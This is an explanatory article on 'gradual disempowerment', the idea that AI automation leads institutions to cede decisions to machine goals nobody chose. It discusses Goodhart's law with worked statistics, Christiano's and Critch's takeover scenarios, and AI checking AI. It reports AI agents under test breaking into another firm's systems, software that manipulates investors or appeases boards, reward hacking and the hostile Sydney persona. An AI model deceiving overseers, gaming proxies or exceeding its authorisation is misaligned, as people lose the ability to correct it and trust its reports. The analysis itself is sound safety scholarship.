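# AI automation of work and the gradual handover of decisions to machine goals

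## What the claim is and where it came from

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose control of their societies as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over their work. Companies, governments and individuals would give AI systems first tasks and later decisions, each time for a reason that makes sense in that case, until they could no longer easily take the decisions back. This would happen without any machine rebelling or anyone planning the outcome.

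Suppose a company makes hammers. A rival has bought robots that shape the heads and fit the handles at lower cost, so the company buys them too. The new line runs all night, faster than the foremen can follow, and within a year the company uses software to monitor it as well. The software now holds the figures on breakages, costs and orders, so the managers ask it what to make next month. After enough months of good suggestions, they approve them without reading closely, and the company makes whatever the software predicts will earn the most, for whichever customers pay. By then, some of those customers may be other companies' purchasing software. The journalist Shaun Raviv uses a hammer maker to explain the idea in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (October 2026). He asks the reader to imagine being a chief executive who has known the workers'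 families for years but dismisses the workers because the competitor already has the robots.

The story contains three claims, and a person can accept one and still reject the next:

1. Automation is profitable. Organisations gain by giving work to AI systems, and those that hold back lose ground to those that do not.
2. Decisions follow the work. Once a system does a job, people find it cheaper and apparently safer to let the system make the choices the job involves, and they drift from deciding to approving.
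3. The resulting goals escape human understanding. The outcomes that these systems together steer towards are no longer ones that people chose, can inspect or can change.

Power looms made weaving cheaper without choosing what cloth to weave, so automation can be profitable without moving any decisions to machines. A decision can also move without its purpose becoming obscure. A navigation app chooses the route, but the driver knows what the app is for and can ignore it. The motive can be military as well as financial, since an army that fears a faster enemy has much the same reason to automate as a firm that fears a cheaper competitor. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, said that people increasingly leave decisions to AI, including the choice of whom to kill in war.

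### How it differs from a revolt or a coup

Most public discussion of AI catastrophe concerns something quicker than a gradual handover. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) covers the better-known scenarios: an engineered disease, a nuclear war, and the thought experiment in which machines turn the whole Earth into paper clip factories. In CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (September 2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton imagines a system that is told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and works out that the best way is to get rid of people. Alex Turner, who resigned from Google's AI division, imagines a business telling its AI to make as much money as possible and the AI seizing control with drone strikes and perhaps a plague. In stories like these, a powerful system acts against people's wishes and defeats them at a definite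 moment.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the paper that gave the idea its name, assumes neither a sharp jump in capability nor a coordinated bid for power by AI systems. Jay Chooi, who founded a company that tracks robot capabilities, told CBS News that AI could take over the world "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do". The clearest difference between this gradual handover and a seizure of control by AI is probably that people permit the handover. The hammer company's managers gave every permission themselves, whereas nobody had given the decision to attack to the roughly 700 AI agents under test at OpenAI that broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026.

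A deliberate seizure of power by a few people is a separate worry. In that case, a general or a chief executive uses obedient machines to get what they want without needing anyone else's consent. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the debate often centres on this concentration of power. They add the possibility that power passes to the AI systems themselves, at the expense of people in general. At an early stage the two could look identical, since the hammer company's owners grow richer in both. The difference shows only when the owners want something that the system does not deliver.

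Some objections to the sudden scenarios apply less to the gradual version, which does not need a machine that can outwit every defender at once. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, for example, dismissed the doomsday arguments to the Los Angeles Times as "sci-fi". I think another objection is stronger against the gradual version than against the sudden one. Optimists cited by the Los Angeles Times point out that nuclear power, the population explosion and the Y2K computer bug did not end in disaster, because people, governments and corporations adjust and fix problems as they emerge. A slow process gives them time to do this. Proponents have to answer that the institutions that would adjust are themselves handing over their decisions, and much of the later argument depends on whether that answer is right.

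Official risk assessments tend to treat loss of control separately from AI's effects on work and human autonomy. The International AI Safety Report 2026 treats loss of control as a case where at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, according to ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, a summary for security professionals; expert opinion on its likelihood ranges from implausible to likely enough to worry about. Effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy fall under a different heading, "systemic risks", according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*. The claim about gradual handover treats these systemic risks as a route to loss of control.

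### The basic terms

*Labour automation* is the use of machines, here AI systems, to do tasks that people were paid to do. Much of the recent concern is about *AI agents*, which use software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. A chatbot can answer a question about which home insurance is cheapest, while an agent would collect the quotes, fill in the forms and cancel the old policy. The Los Angeles Times reported that during 2026 some users set up agents to do market research, compare insurance plans, contact suppliers and negotiate contracts, though the agents remained prone to errors.

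*Delegation* means letting an AI system make a choice, or prepare it so fully that a person only approves it. A driver who always taps "accept" on the suggested route has delegated the choice of route. *Handover* is the cumulative result of many delegations, when people can no longer easily take the decisions back. The driver can simply switch the app off, but a delivery company will struggle to do so if its drivers never learned the streets and its promised delivery times depend on the app. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described the extreme case, in which people have delegated all the work to something like 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no other option left, the system could stop them from reversing course, and nearly everyone "doing anything in the world" would oppose the reversal.

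*Human oversight* is the means by which people monitor, correct or overrule an automated system, such as a teacher re-reading a sample of machine-marked essays, with the power to change the marks. Economists distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what is decided. Whether oversight amounts to control depends on whether the people overseeing the system have real authority. A mayor who signs every letter her office drafts has formal authority over the letters, but if she never changes a word, whoever writes the drafts has the real authority.

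A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for something that people value but cannot measure directly. Reported crime is a proxy for crime, and a police force can lower the reported figure by discouraging reports. A *machine goal* is the outcome that an AI system's behaviour actually steers towards, which may differ from what its makers told or trained it to do. For example, a video app meant to please viewers may in practice steer towards minutes watched. *Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system, or an institution, produces what people want. A bus company is well aligned if its buses run where and when people need them, whatever its managers' motives. Kulveit and colleagues use the word for both machines and institutions, and add that an institution can be fairly well aligned without being just and without satisfying everyone.

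The *labour share* is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. If a bakery has 100 dollars left after paying for flour and electricity, and 60 go to the bakers and 40 to the owner, its labour share is 60%. Kulveit and colleagues note that the labour share in the United States has stayed near 60% for over a century. If robots ran the bakery, it could sell more bread than ever while its labour share fell close to zero.

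### From Wiener to the news

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named the field of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was the first to put the fear in technical terms. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common reassurance that machines must stay open to human correction because nothing comes out of them that people have not put in. He complained that this reassurance had led many people to laugh off the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might come to control mankind. Wiener pointed to checkers programs that kept a record of past games and adjusted the weight they gave to each feature of a position according to what had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had written it and surprise them with its choices.

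Wiener argued that a machine that works much faster than people may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism may then come too late to matter. He added that people need both the power to intervene and the information to know when to use it. He compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because the muscles send back no signal of their position. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a process too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it", or, in the terms above, a proxy.

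Wiener also used slavery to illustrate authority that has become merely formal. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but the two wishes conflict. Wiener supposed that many clever Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans must in practice have directed their masters.

Wiener did not explain why people would keep giving the machine more to decide. His bottle maker goes bankrupt, which is a harsh correction, whereas the modern claim requires machine goals that remain profitable. His sense of timing also calls for some caution about the whole tradition. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he expected an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour, but factories still employ people for such work three-quarters of a century later.

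The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander supplied the missing motive for this handover in 2016, in the Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?*. He pictured a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the human race, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders want a comfortable retirement. A mother buys a car to drive her child to soccer. The company exists to make a profit, but the profit serves many other purposes. Alexander then removed the people in turn. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them and another algorithm runs the firm. Each replacement is a good decision for the shareholders. Next, an automated investment fund replaces the shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If this happened everywhere, the economy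 would show all the usual signs of growth but would no longer benefit anyone.

Alexander himself objected that every chain of demand should end in a human customer, since the first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on. Every chain of ownership should likewise end in a human investor. A loop without people could then arise only by accident. A maker of mining robots that accepts steel as payment, and a steel producer that accepts mining robots, might go on trading with each other indefinitely. Or each of a hundred layers of companies might serve the next one slightly wrong, until the last has little to do with anyone's needs. He was unsure how likely either accident was, and worried more about companies that still had human owners but pursued shareholder value with no scruples except those programmed into them.

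He wrote the best-known early description of gradual loss of control, but he did not expect it to come true. "I don't think the future will be like this," he said, because he thought a superintelligent system would more likely emerge suddenly in a laboratory, before an economy had time to form around it. His objection about owners and customers also still stands, unless human ownership can become a formality.

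Later writers took the picture more seriously as a forecast. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) described a slow failure in which easily measured goals come to steer society, and rejected the stereotype of a surprise attack. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, credited Alexander and described a "production web" of automated companies that competition pushes beyond human control. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues extended the idea from the economy to states and culture, arguing that such institutions serve people largely because they need people's participation.

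By October 2026 the worry had reached general news. Raviv's article for CBS News warns of a future in which people are thoughtless "approvers" of what machines propose. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, told him that people lose skills they stop practising, and that there may then be no human left who can fix things when they go wrong. Such coverage shows that the worry has spread but adds little to the case that it is correct.

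### What could count as evidence

Nobody has observed the end state, so each piece of evidence bears on only part of the chain. To study whether automation pays, economists build models with stated assumptions about wages, machine costs and competition, then work out when a firm will automate and who gains if all its rivals do the same. They can use such a model to show that competition alone would be enough to produce a bad result, but finding out whether real firms are in that position requires measuring which tasks AI systems can complete and which of those tasks employers actually use them for. Employers may use AI for far fewer tasks than it can complete.

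It is harder to see from outside whether people hand over decisions along with the work. Other formal models describe when a person with the right to decide gains by leaving the choice to someone better informed. Usage records from AI companies show how much people leave to the system in practice, but not whether they check the answers afterwards. Researchers can count the errors that people supervising AI catch and miss in experiments, but the experiments usually last hours rather than years, with little at stake. Case reports describe institutions that let a machine decide when the stakes were real, but such cases tend to become public because something went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

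The idea that people cannunderstand the machines' goals has the least direct support. Researchers can put an AI system in a situation where its instructions conflict with getting a high measured score, record which it follows, and test whether human reviewers notice. But such a test covers one system in one set-up, while the claim concerns millions of interacting systems. Surveys of experts, managers and workers record what they expect or intend, which is useful mainly because managers' intentions help determine how much they delegate.

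The strongest evidence against the claim would be a set of organisations that had automated most of their work for years and prospered under real competition while people still regularly overruled the machines.

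## Why delegated decisions may drift towards goals nobody chose

When managers let software plan production, the company begins to follow the software's goal. That goal can differ from what the managers wanted in several ways, depending on which of three things people mean by "machine goal".

The *written objective* is the quantity that engineers tell a system to increase, such as minutes watched on a video app. The *learned goal*, which is a machine goal in the sense used so far, is what the trained system actually steers towards. Nobody writes the learned goal. It comes from training, which adjusts a vast set of internal numbers until the system scores well, and quite different goals can produce equally good scores. A recommender trained on minutes watched may have learned to find videos that people enjoy, or videos that people cannot stop watching. Its makers may be unable to tell which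 until it is used by viewers for whom the two differ, so researchers test trained systems to find out what they pursue. The *collective direction* is the outcome that many systems and organisations together push towards. Ten video apps competing for the same evenings may lead people across a country to sleep an hour less, even though this was neither the written objective nor the learned goal of any of them.

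A company can rewrite a bad objective, or retrain a system that it discovers has learned the wrong goal, but it cannot change the collective direction alone because its rivals would continue as before.

### Getting what people can measure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano distinguishes goals that people can reach by trial and error from goals that require them to understand what they are doing. In his example, a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or model Bob's behaviour and search for whatever would win his vote. Both methods suit any goal that the campaign can measure quickly. They are much less use to a friend who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether he has got it right. Similarly, it is easier to raise people's reported life satisfaction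 than to help them live well, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their effective control over resources.

Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Christiano argues that machine learning increases the advantage these goals have over others, because it can try an enormous number of strategies for reaching any measurable target. In his account, people's discussion of the future they want still steers society today, but its influence weakens relative to that of reasoning developed through trial and error.

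People will try to harness this power with proxies, and Christiano expects the proxies to diverge from what they are meant to measure. In his scenario, companies pursue profit by delivering value to consumers until manipulating consumers and capturing regulators become the most profitable methods. Investors still own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they try to use the money to change something, their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. Such manipulation is one way human ownership could become a formality, even if, as Scott Alexander reassures readers, every chain of ownership ends in a human investor.

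For a while, people can correct the problem by improving the proxy and adding rules against the worst abuses. As the system grows more complex, however, repairing the proxies becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning. People then hand the repairs to trial and error as well, which needs a measurable target of its own. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals work against any large attempt at reform.

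Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Many people would vaguely sense this, and populist movements would push for reform without knowing what to reform. A state that slowed automation would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people would sincerely disagree, since people really would be getting richer for a time.

This is his account of what happens if developers fail at "intent alignment", which means building systems that try to do what their users want. He gives no data and leaves open how far a proxy diverges from its goal when a machine optimizes the proxy strongly, a question statisticians can partly answer.

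### A worked example of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave *Goodhart's law* its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, lists four mechanisms behind the law. The simplest, "regressional" Goodhart, requires only that the proxy correlate imperfectly with the goal.

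Suppose a company uses software to score business plans and adopts the plan with the highest score. Each score is the plan's true value to the company's customers plus an error. The true values and errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

If the software evaluates 10 plans, the highest-scoring plan has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. With 1,000 plans, those averages rise to about 4.6 and 2.3. Half the apparent gain is illusory in both cases, because the top plan's high score comes from both quality and luck, which vary equally here.

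*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives the general rule for normal distributions. With independent errors, the share of a high score that is real equals the variance of the true value divided by the sum of the variances of the true value and the error. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1, doubling the standard deviation of the errors from 1 to 2 would cut the real share from half to a fifth. The best of 1,000 plans would then score about 7.2 and be worth about 1.4.

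A company that took its scores at face value would always get less than it expected. It would still do better by searching 1,000 plans than by searching 10, because true value keeps rising with the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign". Among the very highest scorers, the ranking becomes less and less useful for identifying the best plan, but all of the plans are good. They find the same pattern when error and true value are correlated, provided true value varies more than error. If real proxies behaved like this, Christiano's story would describe little worse than wasted effort.

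### When a few errors are enormous

The reassuring result depends on the errors following a bell curve, in which extreme values almost never occur. Adult heights roughly follow one, and nobody is ten times as tall as average. Statisticians call the distribution of wealth *heavy-tailed* because a few people have thousands of times the average. The errors in a score would be heavy-tailed if a few plans were hugely overrated, for example because they exploited a loophole in how the company counts its profits.

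We can see the effect by changing the example slightly, so that 99 plans in 100 keep their original errors and each remaining plan gets an error between 10 and 1,000, regardless of how good the plan is.

| Plans searched | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value, one plan in 100 hugely overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
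| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

Among 10 plans there is a 90% chance that none is hugely overrated, so the company does almost as well as before. Among 1,000 there are usually about ten such plans, and the software picks the most overrated one, which is on average no better than a plan drawn at random. Searching more plans has therefore left the company worse off, even though its reported score has risen into the hundreds.

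El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed this pattern mathematically. When true value has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law (a standard heavy-tailed distribution), selecting harder for high scores first raises true value, then lowers it to what a random choice would give. When true value and error both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. If true value does, so that a few plans are far better than the rest and the errors are more modest, a high score becomes an excellent guide. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise concludes from this line of work that optimisation is useful while the goal has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the errors' tail grows heavier.

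For the dangerous cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. By that limit, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, which most managers would consider very good, is safe only for discarding the worse half of the options. Picking the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. But their results also show that the limit depends heavily on the details. In one setting where both distributions were heavy-tailed, the harm set in only when selection kept about one option in four million.

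If errors in the score are independent of true value, choosing the top-scoring option is at worst no better than choosing at random. The result can be worse than random only if the overrated options also tend to be bad. If the hugely overrated plans in the table each had a true value of −3, the top-scoring plan of 1,000 would be worth about −3. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when errors are linked to true value in this way, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad, even if the errors average zero and have a small variance. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse another case of linked errors, in which true value falls towards its minimum as the required score rises. Christiano's examples have this structure. Suppressing complaints, for instance, both improves a police force's figures and makes citizens less safe.

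El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to like whatever the system has shown before. The designers' measure of satisfaction relied on too low an estimate of how easily the user's taste would shift. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the measure and the user's true satisfaction correlated at 0.8. But the version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best version available had 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the simulation as suggestive, not as evidence that Goodhart's law operates this way in practice.

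The direct evidence so far about the tails of real proxies is mildly reassuring. Developers commonly train a program called a *reward model* to imitate human ratings, then train a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They also penalise the chatbot for straying far from its original behaviour. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that if the reward model's errors have light tails, developers can relax the penalty and usefulness keeps rising. If the errors have heavy tails, a chatbot can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before this training. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ, because heavy tails are common elsewhere. Reward models are also very different from profit or crime figures, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring the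 tails of proxies in real applications as future work.

### The production web

Christiano's story begins with a bad measure, but Critch's assumes less has gone wrong, since each system in it does roughly the job its buyer wanted. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff itself, and firms that automate less start to fall behind. Mostly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another. Together with robot-run factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Their human workers leave with generous payoffs, and everyone gets plenty of cheap goods.

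An observer could loosely describe each firm's objective as "maximizing production" in its industry. Critch adds that the true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, which were trained to produce good business practices in the early days of the software. Although the written objective is harmless, nobody can read the learned goal, and board members can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts are little help, because they judge competition cases by whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the firms too heavily to stop them. In Critch's ending, the web of firms gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

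Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one version, the software replaces managers first, and in another it starts with engineers. In one, automated firms abandon the banks because they are too slow, and in another the banks automate themselves to keep up. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Competitive pressure keeps the economy on course in the same way, so repairing one AI system or shutting down one company would not change where the economy is heading.

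It is doubtful, though, that every system in this story could be free of faults. Software that really served a firm's shareholders would warn the board that those shareholders were about to run short of water. Software that keeps the board content while the outcome gets worse has learned a bad goal, and the story becomes one of ordinary misalignment repeated in thousands of firms. A defender of the story can reply that the boards may have told the software to stop consulting them, because consultation takes time and rivals do not pause for it. Each board would then get what it asked for, but would prefer that all the boards had asked for something else.

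This reply works only if restraint puts a firm at a severe disadvantage, and some kinds of restraint slow growth only slightly. Suppose one owner reinvests everything and another spends 5% of the returns on people. By the time the first owner's capital has grown 10,000-fold, the second owner's has grown about 6,300-fold, so the second owner has a smaller share of the economy but is not ruined. But if a firm loses a contract because it took a day to consult its board, restraint may put it out of business. The production web therefore depends much more on how fiercely firms compete than on any one machine's goals.

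### Institutions have corrected bad proxies before

Firms and bureaucracies pursued proxies long before computers, and people kept them roughly under control. When schools drilled pupils for tests, for example, examiners changed the tests. Christiano accepts the comparison with AI. He writes that in the short term, the forces taking control away from people would look much like corporate lobbying, or like the familiar problem of agents serving themselves instead of the people who hired them. He even expects reasonable people to disagree about whether the AI systems' long-term goals are worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

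He therefore has to explain why correction would fail this time. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019), a sceptical response, identifies his explanation as the claim that easily measured goals have a much larger advantage in machine learning than among people and human-made institutions.

The table above suggests how that could be true. A committee compares perhaps ten plans and rarely encounters one that is hugely overrated, so its good record is weak evidence about software that compares a million. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues) similarly argues that AI systems may follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do, and so move outcomes further from what people want. Both replies have a weakness. More search is dangerous only if there are large errors to find, and the people who maintain a proxy can use the same software to find its loopholes before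 anyone exploits them.

Much then depends on whether people keep the means to correct what they have delegated. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may still have effective decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A town that lets software set its bus timetable has lost very little if it still employs planners who could write one by hand. The proxy argument gives a reason for the timetable to get worse, but to explain why the town would dismiss its planners, proponents have to rely on the cost savings that led it to buy the software.

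### Using AI to check AI

A newer objection is that AI can help people judge outcomes as well as produce them. A resident who cannot read a 900-page budget could ask an AI assistant how the budget would affect her street. If evaluation improves as fast as optimisation, people need not fall behind.

This kind of help makes a large difference in the worked example. Suppose four evaluators score each of the 1,000 plans, with independent, normally distributed errors, and the company averages their scores. The winning plan is then truly worth about 2.9, up from 2.3 with a single evaluator, while the best available plan is worth about 3.2. The company could guard against rare but enormous errors by using the middle score of five evaluators. An enormous error would then raise a plan's middle score that far only if at least three evaluators made one. If each evaluator independently overrates one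 plan in 100 this way, that happens to about one plan in 100,000.

These gains disappear if the evaluators make the same mistakes. Five assistants built on one underlying model may all overrate the same plan, making the middle score as wrong as any single one. The Australian research body Gradient Institute warns that in systems of many AI agents, one unusual case can make all the agents that share a model fail at once. They reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, so the person monitoring them sees agreement. Buying evaluators from different companies would help, but perhaps less than it seems, because those companies also train their models on the approval of human raters, who share blind spots.

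Christiano further replied in 2019 that people would also have to train the checking systems by trial and error, on some measure of successful checking. How much this matters probably depends on the subject. If a system evaluates weather forecasts, its makers can check its judgments against the weather the next day and keep correcting it for as long as they like. If it evaluates whether a new law makes a country better to live in, the answer may not be known for decades, and the people who trained it will have relied on how convincing its reports sounded.

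Human effort could fill some of that gap. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with an audience member that people are more likely to understand an AI system when there are fewer systems and more human labour goes into each one. Companies that automate to save labour will tend to have more systems and fewer people to study each of them.

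## The argument that institutions serve people because they need their work

A town that replaces its bus planners with software loses the people who could have corrected the software. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it also loses people it had to keep satisfied. While the town needed planners, it had to pay them, listen to them now and then, and be somewhere they were willing to live. The software needs only electricity and a licence. If software replaced people in nearly every job, institutions would lose much of their reason to serve people.

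### The six claims

The argument consists of six claims, which in slightly plainer words are:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them on purpose, and they cannot run without people's labour and thought.
3. As they come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
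4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI systems may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people become disempowered, meaning that they can no longer command resources or influence outcomes to any real extent. At the extreme they could not even feed or protect themselves.

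The last claim is the conclusion, and the others are its premises. The argument also requires AI systems to become more competitive than people in almost every role, a premise that the list omits but Kulveit and colleagues state elsewhere. If people stayed indispensable in even a few large occupations, they would keep some of their leverage.

The argument also needs a reason why weaker human influence would lead to worse results, since institutions could keep serving people even without needing their work. The proposed reasons are competition, which rewards whoever removes people soonest, and the flawed proxies that institutions already pursue. The argument is therefore open to doubts about how fiercely firms compete and how badly those proxies go wrong.

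*Explicit influence* is what people do deliberately to steer an institution, such as voting, striking or refusing to buy from a company. *Implicit influence* comes from the institution's need for people. Parents can vote for a party that promises better schools, but even if they have no vote, a government whose factories and tax offices need literate workers has a reason to build schools. According to Kulveit and colleagues, for example, autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, and this helped bring about democracy two generations later.

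They suspect that implicit influence does more to keep institutions serving people, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. They may be right, but without an example of such a society, nobody can check the claim directly.

### What would change in the economy, the state and culture

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and most consumers have money because they or someone in their household works. Whatever their motives, companies therefore mostly produce what people want. If AI systems did the work, less of the revenue would reach households, and companies would have less reason to make bread and more reason to make computer chips for one another. Estimating how far wages would fall requires economic models.

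People would also have fewer ways to push back. A strike works because the employer cannot easily replace the strikers. A cigarette maker may struggle to recruit good chemists who dislike the product, but it could run AI chemists at the same price as anybody else. Governments add to the temptation to replace people with AI because they tax and regulate human labour but barely tax or regulate AI labour.

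Some of the damage could come before machines can do the work. A student who expects software to read X-rays has less reason to become a radiologist, and a hospital has less reason to train her. The resulting shortage of radiologists makes the software necessary, even if it works less well than hoped. Kulveit and colleagues call this *anticipatory disinvestment*.

Governments depend on people for money, force and administration. A government funded by taxes on its people's work does better when they are healthy, educated and inventive, and it relies on most of them to pay without coercion. Soldiers and police come from the population, so a ruler who harms it too much risks being disobeyed. The coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Autonomous weapons would remove the risk of disobedience, and automated surveillance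 could let a government stop a protest before it began. In courts and offices, software that drafts, interprets and applies the law could make the law too complicated for citizens to use without more software.

Elections might continue throughout. In Kulveit and colleagues' milder version, crime falls, public services improve and tax revenue rises. Ministers still sign the laws, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is.

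The argument about culture is less familiar. It draws on the study of cultural evolution, which treats customs, beliefs and stories as spreading somewhat as species do. Until now they could spread only through people. A recipe or a way of settling quarrels caught on partly because it helped the community that used it, and a belief that destroyed its believers tended to die with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on such material themselves, so an idea could spread because machines reproduce it easily, whether or not it helps people.

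An early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1. But the harm was slight, and people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating. The need for human hosts has also never restrained harmful culture very strictly. Smoking, for example, spread around the world even though it killed a large share of the people who took it up. The argument that people will lose influence over culture therefore seems weaker than the argument about wages or armies.

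### Why one institution may fail to protect another

A state can tax companies, voters can replace a government, and newspapers can shame both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence that lets the economy, the state and culture correct one another can do harm just as easily. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies already have an interest in resisting regulation, and as their profits rise, they have more money to resist it.

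Using one institution to repair another can also overload the first. Suppose AI systems take over most paid work, and the government taxes AI companies to send every household 30,000 dollars a year. The payments solve the problem of income, but households that could once put pressure on the government by refusing to pay taxes now depend on money it can cut off. Their security then rests largely on elections, while AI weakens the state's other ties to them. If people respond by making the state follow public opinion more closely, say through frequent referendums, they give more power to whatever shapes public opinion.

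Still, a well-run state can repair an economy and a failing economy can corrupt a state, so the links between institutions give no reason to expect decline. The argument needs all three institutions to weaken at about the same time. Kulveit and colleagues think they will, because each has the same incentive to replace people with something cheaper and better. A country whose courts and civil service automated 20 years later than its companies would have a much better chance of avoiding decline.

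### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In *relative disempowerment*, people keep or increase their wealth while their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues cite Indigenous peoples in North America as a partial parallel to relative disempowerment. Indigenous artists there have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

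Rising prices can turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment. Suppose people's total income doubles while the whole economy, most of it now AI systems trading with one another, grows a hundredfold. People's share of income falls from 100% to 2%, but they can buy twice as much of anything whose price has stayed the same. But land is in fixed supply. If its price rises in step with the economy, people's doubled income buys a fiftieth of the land it used to. Food would become more expensive as farmland did, while films and computer games might be almost free.

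The example leaves out that people own the land to begin with, and owners gain when its price rises. But they might not be able to keep it. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whose work Kulveit and colleagues draw on, raised the possibility that people would become too weak to defend their property rights. Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues also cite, points to the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those families stayed comfortable for generations, though, so their history is a precedent for people losing relative power rather than going hungry.

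In 2024, Andrew Critch, who described the production web, estimated a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that ended in human extinction, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. Kulveit and colleagues quote his estimate but offer no probability of their own.

### What oil money does to governments

Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government lives largely on payments from abroad, such as oil revenue, that few of its citizens help to produce. Such a government has little need of its people's taxes, although nobody can observe a state that has no need of people at all. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as their main example of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine base their 2025 essay *The Intelligence Curse* on the same comparison. They argue that AI could do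 to governments and companies what oil has done to many states, because the powerful lose their incentive to invest in people when income no longer comes from people.

The idea behind the comparison comes from European history. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that rulers who needed money and soldiers for their wars had to bargain with the subjects who could supply them, and that representative institutions grew partly out of these bargains. If so, a ruler with oil income can avoid this bargaining. John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, saw little evidence that taxation had led to representation there, either in the past or in the twentieth century. He argued that heavy taxes had provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy.

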